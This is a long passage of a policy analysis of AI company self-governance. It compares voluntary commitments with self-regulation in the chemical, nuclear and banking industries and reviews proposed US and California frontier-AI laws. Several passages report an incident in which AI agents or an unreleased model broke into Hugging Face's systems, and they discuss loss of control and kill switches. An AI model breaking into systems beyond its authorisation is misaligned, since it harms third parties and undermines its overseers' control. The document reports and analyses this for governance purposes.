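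Even so, under the law only one company is rushing instead of two. Whether that makes the world safer depends on what the extra 5 lets the foreign company do. A government can also regulate foreign developers that want to sell in its market, as the EU does. And a country whose companies are well ahead can spend part of the lead on safety, although its companies will disagree about how large a lead is enough. The foreign-rival argument supports trade conditions and international agreements at least as well as it supports leaving domestic companies unregulated.

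### The people who bear the risk

The benefits so far have gone to the two companies, but most victims of a catastrophe would be people who had never bought anything from either one.

If the first table instead gave both companies 6 when they both rush, they would prefer rushing together to taking care together and would have no reason to want an agreement. An industry pact can solve the problem of companies trapped in a race that none of them wants, but it cannot protect outsiders when the companies prefer to race.

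A defender of self-governance might answer that executives and their families would also suffer in a catastrophe, and that the company would lose everything. This is true of the very worst outcomes, but much less true of a disaster that kills 10,000 people in another country.

Self-governance also raises the question of who has the right to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer estimates that a release has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, which is 100 expected deaths, and that the model's medical uses will save more than 100 lives. Even if the calculation is right, the people exposed to the risk didn't choose the company's directors and can't remove them.

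Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, tested six ways of governing AI against requirements from political theory. The voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories did worst. Rost rated them "failing" on four of the six:

- legitimacy, because the companies define the risks and choose the tests without any democratic authority;
- accountability, because no outside body can demand an explanation or impose consequences;
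- non-domination, because the people affected can't contest a company's decisions;
- resilience, because nothing takes over if a company's internal safeguards fail.

By comparison, US regulation of AI medical devices failed on none.

Rost made all the ratings alone, and acknowledged that they might result more from the weak design of voluntary schemes than from the power of the models. The accountability rating also seems too harsh for companies under SB 53, since California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. The ratings for legitimacy and non-domination are harder to dispute, because under SB 53 the company decides how much risk the public should bear.

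Public officials also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and citizens can't contest much of the US benchmark because it is classified. These problems are reasons to want officials to publish their rules, but they are poor reasons to leave the decision with a company, because voters can replace a government and courts can review what it does.

### Judging one's own case

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Two of the directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

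In *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board*, published in The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that they had once hoped OpenAI's structure could be a model for others. Experience had persuaded them that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure for profit. They wanted governments to regulate, but warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and shield the early leaders from competition.

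Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied for the new board four days later. They said an outside review had found that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about the pace of development or about what OpenAI had told its investors and customers. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" themselves. But they agreed that AI needs effective regulation (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*).

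The reply does not settle much. The old board complained that Altman was not candid with it, and the review did not list candour among the concerns it ruled out. But the directors who dismissed him never gave the staff a convincing explanation, so the failure may have been partly their own. Still, the board's decision was reversed in less than a week, even though it had the legal power to remove the chief executive and no duty to maximise profit, which is more independence than most companies give anyone inside them.

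Company safety teams usually have limited independence. Caputo (2024) argued in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that laboratories' public-interest teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. One reply is that companies can build this independence themselves. State attorneys general required OpenAI to strengthen its safety committee in 2025, but they had leverage because they could have objected to the company's restructuring.

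### Companies that promise nothing

Self-governance does not constrain a company that declines to take part. A developer can decline to sign the Seoul commitments, publish no framework and release its model weights publicly, and no rival's policy will stop it. Customers may put some pressure on the developer, but it may not care much about them if it gives its model away.

Statutes also have gaps here, especially for foreign developers. But a legislature can close some of those gaps without the developer's consent, for example by requiring operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, as SB 1047 proposed.

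### Disclosure and licensed private regulators

Many people reject both pure self-governance and detailed government control. Mandatory disclosure is the mildest alternative, and California and New York have adopted it. In the game, disclosure makes repeated play and customer pressure more effective, because both depend on seeing which companies rushed. It doesn't change the payoffs of a company that nobody can punish.

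Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the proposal as a system in which the government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators that compete to oversee developers, and audits those regulators.

A government might require, for instance, that skilled testers almost never get usable weapon instructions from a model. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could choose its own methods and improve them without waiting for new legislation. This would address the objection that law changes too slowly, while still letting the government decide how much risk is acceptable.

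Private regulators might compete by being lenient. There are only five leading developers, so a regulator that upset one of them could lose a fifth of its market. The government could revoke a lenient regulator's licence, but only if it detected the leniency. It is also difficult to measure how well a regulator prevents a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the government would have to judge regulators by near misses and test results.

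Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in a 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball wanted to combine private expertise with public supervision and to give companies a reason to join.

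Ball's plan would reward careful companies instead of fining those that rush. In the game, a reward of 3 works as well as a penalty of 3. With the reward, a careful company gets 8 against a careful rival and 4 against one that rushes, compared with 7 and 2 for a company that rushes. But the reward is legal protection, so people hurt by misuse would lose the right to sue. California's SB 813 was initially closer to Ball's plan but ended up without the legal protection, which left companies with less reason to seek an audit.

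Mehta's proposal borrows from bank regulation, where safety requirements rise with a bank's size and the risk in the whole system. A public clearinghouse would collect reports about models used inside laboratories. It would demand more testing and tighter controls when capabilities were advancing quickly, which is when a race gives companies the strongest reason to do less of both.

Testing would count for more if the testers had better access to the model. In one illustrative scale, an hour with its weights and internals counts in full, and an hour with only its public interface counts for a fifth as much. Mehta describes these values as placeholders, and proposes starting with a voluntary pilot because no agency has the power to demand the reports. Until Congress acted, the scheme would rely on companies' consent, which critics of self-governance distrust. Mehta sees the scheme as compatible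 with regulatory markets, since the clearinghouse could combine reports from several private regulators and spot a danger building up across companies.

### Institutional reform and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question how much protection developers' rules can provide. They regard AI as transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when bad actors have access to a model.

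They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. A company that makes DNA to order can screen its orders for dangerous sequences, which would obstruct an attacker regardless of which AI model had helped. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is safer from any hacker. Such measures don't depend on a developer's cooperation, so they also help when a company has made no commitments.

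Kapoor and colleagues also want serious reform of institutions, which they value as a source of stability. Such reform suits long-term risks better than most frontier AI laws do. For example, if a city comes to rely on AI for all its decisions, rules about keeping trained officials may matter more than anything in a developer's framework.

Resilience helps less against a sudden loss of control inside a laboratory, and institutions often change slowly. Kapoor and colleagues call for a broad set of defences that includes alignment, so resilience would supplement rules for developers rather than replace them.

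### What the companies now ask of government

OpenAI's position has changed several times. In March 2025, Axios (2025) reported that the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting growth and competition with China. That August, OpenAI (2025) warned Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that the situation "demands more than voluntary commitments".

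Lehane asked Congress for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. He also wanted companies to monitor their models for misalignment and to promptly notify, in writing, anyone whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing. The notice requirement would have applied to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that until Congress acts, it will support state laws that could become a national baseline, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". It has backed the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico, in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, that he was pleasantly surprised by the company's support for Illinois's compulsory audits.

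However, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, a political campaign group that wants federal law to displace state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). The Next Web pointed out that the money is Brockman's, not the company's, and that the two positions are consistent if the real question is which state rules survive.

Anthropic has gone further on one point, because it wants the government to be able to block an unsafe release through a statutory process. Lehane wrote that governments should set shared "safety bars" for when development must slow or stop. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman added in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

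Some observers doubt the companies' motives. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Asking for a law also commits a company to little when nobody expects the law to pass. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington. However, OpenAI was the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026).

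The two-company game suggests a more charitable explanation. Each company gets a payoff of 2 without a penalty and 5 with one, so a company that wanted to be careful would sincerely ask for a rule that also bound its rival. A proposal's details are a better guide to its value than its backers' motives. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI's federal blueprint ties testing, whistleblower and liability provisions to "severe risk" without defining the term. The blueprint would also have a federal office develop the missing tests with the companies being measured.

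Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups objected to that kind of role for companies in a September letter to the Senate. They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. OpenAI also wants binding rules and independent assessment. The two sides disagree more about who should write the tests and whether states may require more than Congress does.

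## What self-regulation achieved in other hazardous industries

AI companies have made public safety commitments only since 2023, so it is too early to tell whether self-governance prevents disasters. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and investment banks tried self-governance earlier, and researchers and auditors have studied how well it worked.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company because most people did not distinguish between them. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes, which contained more than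 100 management practices.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) pointed out that the codes let each company set its own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to verify their assessments. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

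King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic-release reports that US factories have to file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

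Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have led the public to put more pressure on companies outside it.

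The negative effect of membership is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant once the study controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. The evidence that membership did not speed up improvement is stronger.

Later research found a similar result for pollution but a much better one for accidents. In two 2013 papers, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If so, self-regulation works best against harms that also hurt the company.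 A gradual loss of human control over AI would be more like pollution, because it would mostly harm people outside the company.

The programme has changed since the first study. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report credited the research he did with Lenox for helping the programme achieve its promise.

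### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the utilities that ran US nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) to describe how INPO helped transform the industry's poor safety practices. The title refers to the risk that one utility's accident could ruin them all.

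In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, reported that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people, roughly two-thirds of them on loan from the industry, though never from the utility under inspection. The team spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and at least another week on its report.

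INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president read out every site's grade at a private meeting of the chief executives of all 26 utilities. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A grade of 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s.

The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, could see the grades and charged lower premiums for the sites with the best grades. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost this insurance, and none had left. This private insurance was separate from the federal scheme for compensating the public after a nuclear accident.

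Peer pressure had limits, as the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed. INPO began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. It held extra inspections and sent letters, but found the utility's response unsatisfactory. The plant shut down only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to in 1987. INPO then criticised the utility's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

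King and Lenox thought the NRC might explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care had not. They quoted Rees's description of the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also noted that regulation reduced competition between utilities, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that spent less.

According to the oil spill commission, the nuclear industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and its rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Every US nuclear utility belonged to it, so researchers had no non-members for comparison, and federal rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island.

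The system had critics too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought some inspections lacked rigour and asked whether INPO could be impartial when the industry paid for it. The watchdog group POGO, in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who*, accused the NRC of letting significant safety problems fester for years. INPO's reports were also confidential, so the public had to trust INPO to follow its practice of telling the regulator about serious problems.

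### Investment banks that volunteered for supervision

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a voluntary programme to supervise large investment banks. The SEC already regulated the parts of these banks that traded securities for customers, but no law gave it power over their parent companies. Five banks without another main regulator joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

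Joining the programme let them use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital their trading businesses needed to absorb losses. It also satisfied a European rule that would otherwise have restricted their business in Europe. In return, the parent companies agreed to inspections and regular reports.

Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 and had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase with Federal Reserve support. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that the bank had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. SEC staff knew that its mortgage holdings exceeded its internal limits and that it had borrowed heavily, but they did not make it reduce either. They also let the banks' internal auditors do critical work that the rules assigned to external auditors. A team of three monitored each bank, and another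 seven people carried out the inspections.

By late September, Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill had agreed to sell itself, and the other two were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme, concluding in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". He blamed the SEC's lack of legal authority and argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened its mandate.

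That explanation was convenient for the SEC, because it put the blame on Congress. Three days earlier, in *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets*, Cox (2008) had acknowledged that the programme's capital standards were also at fault. They were borrowed from commercial banking, where supervision was compulsory, and had failed there too. The Inspector General did not establish that poor oversight caused Bear Stearns to collapse, but SEC staff saw warning signs and did not press the bank to act. A binding law would have given them more power, but it could not have made them use it or corrected a bad standard.

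Bear Stearns is a warning for readers of AI companies' safety frameworks. A company can meet every requirement and still be in danger if the requirements rely on its own models and nobody has tested those models against a severe enough scenario.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act improved their compliance after committing to police themselves. The study covers 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

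Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep their word, so self-policing was least reliable where regulators needed it most. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing could be useful but could not replace enforcement.

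The findings about threats and surveillance can both be true, because a company can expect regular inspections without feeling that an official forced it to make a particular promise. The facilities that volunteered without a threat may also have been more committed from the start.

Short and Toffel's results suggest that the promises Anthropic made under export controls in June 2026 may be less dependable than promises a company makes freely and carries out under routine inspection. However, evidence from air pollution may not apply to AI, and the threat of new controls remains.

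### Which conditions hold for AI developers

According to King's later article, effective programmes face pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, have impartial checks on compliance, and have a way to revise the rules. The table compares the three schemes and the leading AI developers on four conditions that recur in the evidence.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | SEC programme | AI developers, December 2026 |
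|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Not required | Every two years, by peers | By a small SEC team | At some companies, mostly by agreement |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Low grades, higher premiums, lost jobs | Weak, because banks could leave | Small state fines, larger EU ones |
| Public authority | Did not enforce the codes | Could shut a plant | No power over parent companies | Strong in the EU, uncertain in the US |
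| Common fate | Shared reputation | Very strong | Shared exposure to a panic | Partial |

A common fate is not enough to make an industry restrain its weaker members. Chemical companies shared a reputation and banks could all suffer in a panic, yet neither group did this well. Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes emerged in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. Such an industry can try to improve its safety or its image, and King and Lenox warned that a trade association may choose to work on public perception.

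A disaster at one AI developer would probably bring stricter rules for all of them. But developers also compete for customers, who could switch to OpenAI when Anthropic withdrew Fable in June. Developers that publish model weights from abroad may escape the stricter rules, even if their own accident prompted them.

Outside inspection has improved most. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may see as much as a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) did, and they do not work for a competitor. But INPO inspected every US nuclear plant, while an AI company can still refuse to let assessors in. Illinois's mandatory audits do not start until 2028.

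Frontier AI developers face weaker sanctions than INPO's. No insurer is known to make a developer's cover depend on a safety grade from its peers, and the industry has nothing like INPO's meeting of chief executives.

The EU's AI Office can order a model off the market, much as the NRC can shut down a nuclear plant, but no US regulator has a comparable general power over AI models. Leading developers therefore work under some of the conditions that helped INPO, but not the combination of compulsory inspection, peer pressure and a domestic regulator with clear authority.

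### Where the comparison breaks down

INPO had 26 utilities, whereas only five companies lead frontier AI. A small group can agree on rules more easily, and these companies could afford a similar body, since INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million divided among five developers would be about $20 million each. But peer inspection would be awkward, because almost every experienced inspector would work for a direct rival and could learn the inspected company's trade secrets. The oil spill commission raised the same concern about oil companies and added that they would want assurance that cooperating on safety would not break competition law. Independent assessors avoid part of this problem because they do not work for a rival.

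AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. A nuclear plant can run for decades on a known design, so an inspection every two years makes sense. If a developer released a new leading model every six months, four would appear between inspections. Inspectors would have to be based at the company or focus on its procedures, and procedures that worked for one model might fail for a more capable one.

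The utilities also had a serious accident to learn from, Three Mile Island, before they created INPO. Before the accident, each had behaved like an "island unto itself", in Rees's words. The Hugging Face attack may be a similar warning for AI companies, since it caused alarm without killing anyone. But it has not led them to create a body that inspects and grades them all, and the next accident may be too large to learn from.

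The hardest problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a frontier developer's safety. King and Lenox could count pounds of toxic chemicals because the law required factories to report them, and they doubted that a similar study would be possible in many other industries. INPO could count emergency shutdowns and measure workers' exposure to radiation. Benchmarks can measure an AI model's capabilities and whether it refuses certain requests, but they can't measure how close its developer has come to a catastrophe.

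Counting near misses, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, would be a start. The count would need to account for how much each company uses its agents and how closely it monitors them. Otherwise, a careful developer that detected ten break-ins would look worse than a careless one that missed fifty.

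## What stays uncovered without binding rules, and what proposed laws would add

Peer inspection of US nuclear plants had a federal regulator behind it that could shut a reactor. American AI developers answer to no such regulator, and the rules that now apply to them leave five gaps:

1. No required level of safety. A developer can find that its model poses a grave risk, release it as its own framework allows, and still comply with California's SB 53.
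2. No compulsory independent audit in most places. Illinois's audits start only in 2028, and California's audit laws of September 2026 do not yet audit a single model, as de Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.
3. No clear and reviewable US power to stop a release. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's Fable off the market with a private letter that relied on a doubtful reading of export law, and no court ruled on it.
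4. Developers and models outside the thresholds. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the main duties in California and New York do not apply to them.
5. No duty aimed at long-term risk, or at AI systems that improve their successors. The state definitions require a single incident, so a laboratory that hands its research over to AI has not, by that fact alone, created a catastrophic risk.

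The European Union's AI Act partly closes the gaps on safety levels and on stopping a release. It requires developers to reduce systemic risks and lets the Commission withdraw a model, but only from the EU market.

### The proposals set against the gaps

| Gap | Proposals in Congress | California bills |
|---|---|---|
| Level of safety | Senate draft (duty of care); FRONTIER Act (minimum rules for frameworks) | AB 1 |
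| Independent audit | Great American AI Act draft; FRONTIER Act | AB 1; SB 27 (for reports on computing power) |
| Power to stop a model | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act; Senate draft; Anthropic's draft | AB 1 |
| Companies outside the thresholds | FRONTIER Act (lower revenue test) | AB 1 (lower compute threshold) |
| Long-term risk and self-improving AI | Great American AI Act draft (measuring job losses) | AB 1; SB 27; SB 11 |

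None of these proposals was law on 8 December 2026. Any bill in Congress that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the next Congress begins, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The California bills are at the start of a two-year session that begins in earnest on 4 January, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

### The Great American AI Act draft

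Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. They wanted comments before introducing it, and Newsweek reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it.

Its rules for developers closely follow SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million, would have to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers would also have to report on each new model and notify the government of a critical safety incident within 15 days. The definition of catastrophic risk uses SB 53's figures for casualties and property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the fine could reach $1 million a day. A developer that failed to publish a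 framework for 30 days could owe $30 million, whereas a California court might treat the failure as one violation, punishable by at most $1 million.

The audit is a bigger change. Auditors called independent verification organisations, licensed by the federal testing office CAISI, would check whether a large developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois's auditors will check only whether the developer followed its framework. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

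The draft also contains the only provisions in these federal proposals that address a gradual harm, the loss of jobs to AI. Employers giving notice of a mass layoff would have to state whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses. The Labor Department would publish employment forecasts two, four and eight years ahead for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, and later score their accuracy. These measures would not prevent job losses, but they would give legislators evidence about a change that the definition of catastrophic risk does not cover.

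The summary mentions no power to halt a dangerous model if its developer has followed the rules. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questioned whether transparency and accountability were enough to govern frontier risks.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, which leaves out the chapters on jobs and education. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees that day. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both texts, said comments from researchers and advocates had produced a better bill.

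The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but changes the financial test. A developer counts as large if, over the past three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developer B from the earlier example, with $200 million in revenue, would owe the main duties if it had also met the spending test. A laboratory that had sold almost nothing would still be exempt from them.

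Developer C, whose model took 8×10^25 operations, would have no duties. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs this official to take account of better algorithms, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

The bill is stricter than state law on incident reporting. Developers would have to report stolen model weights and any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so they would very probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with a "cyber weapon". This would cover a criminal who used a model to plan a devastating cyberattack while supervising every step, which SB 53 seems to miss.

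### How safe is safe enough

The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. Every large developer would also need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its framework.

"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a tougher check. A licensed auditor would report at least every six months on whether these developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including risk from models they used only internally.

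Under the bill, risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. An auditor could therefore accept the release of a model with a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm if it would bring $60 billion in benefits, because the expected harm is $20 billion. The test also allows more danger from models with greater benefits.

The bill also does not expressly require developers to reach the acceptable level. After a critical report, the developer must describe the corrective action it "has taken or intends to take", and the auditor must give an opinion on whether that action is adequate. The bill penalizes developers for refusing access or failing to respond, but not for responding with a weak plan. The Under Secretary must write rules on when correction is mandatory, so the standard's strength would depend heavily on those rules.

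Cost is a poor objection to this part of the bill, because a very large developer spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI and a $50 million assessment would add at most 1.5%. The immunity for auditors is more worrying. Victims could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A careless auditor could lose its licence but would pay no damages. The immunity might persuade more firms to enter a tiny profession, which is presumably its purpose.

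### Stopping a model by emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would normally also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. Suppose the Secretary serves one on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it waits until the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide, and the order lapses on 15 April unless a final order replaces it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

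A developer that broke an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This procedure would be a large improvement on that of the June letter to Anthropic. The Secretary would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, show the developer the evidence at a hearing, and notify Congress within three days. The process would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter was based on a different ground, the danger of use by foreign military intelligence, so Commerce might argue that it could still send such a letter.

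Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until there was a final order. If the Secretary lifted a provisional order after five weeks, no court would decide whether the evidence had justified it. Anthropic's restrictions lasted 18 days, so similar restrictions could also end without a judgment.

### Model weights as speech

Constitutional claims would matter most if an order stopped a company from publishing model weights. American courts are very suspicious of "prior restraint", stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's licensing system for exporting it was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code has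 constitutional protection.

Model weights are harder to protect as speech than source code, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. The government could use the same reasoning to defend restrictions on releasing a model that designs pathogens.

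If a court did treat an order as a prior restraint, the procedure would be most open to challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film censor must get a prompt decision from a court, and 45 days without ordinary judicial review would be difficult to defend under that rule.

A system that required approval for every model would be even more exposed. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to this in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release. The FRONTIER Act would allow release by default, so the government would restrain far fewer models.

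Developers might also challenge disclosure duties as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Test results on pathogens are more factual than views about offensive posts, so a duty to disclose safety tests seems easier to defend.

### What the Supreme Court's limits on agencies mean

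Three recent Supreme Court rulings would affect a federal AI regulator. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it gave defendants a right to a jury when the securities regulator seeks to fine them for fraud, which limits agencies' power to impose fines through their own judges.

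These rulings are mostly a reason to write an explicit statute. The FRONTIER Act explicitly includes the power to suspend a model, so the first ruling would be much less of a problem for it than for an export-control letter stretched to cover AI. Its fines would go through the courts. But judges would still decide what counts as an "impending" catastrophe, and a judge might exclude a danger two years away.

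### A kill switch and a duty of care

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. California's SB 1047 would have imposed a similar requirement.

A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Defying the order could cost $20 million a day, twice the figure in the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

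Tom's Hardware describes a power to shut down a deployed model that causes catastrophic harm. If that description is right, the power might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models involved was unreleased and the damage was far from catastrophic. A shutdown order also can't stop copies of an open-weight model from running on other people's computers.

One supporter, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, argued that companies able to shut down their agents would win customers in riskier markets. That may be true of agents that businesses rent, but a company has less commercial reason to build a shutdown system for a model it uses only in its own laboratory.

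The most ambitious federal proposal was under negotiation in the Senate in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had not published a text or agreed how strong this blocking power should be.

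A duty of care would address the lack of a required level of safety more directly than the other federal proposals. It would apply even if a company had fully followed its own policy. But a duty to design with a goal is weaker than a duty to take every reasonable precaution, because a developer could show that it had the goal and still leave out an expensive safeguard. Much would depend on the final wording.

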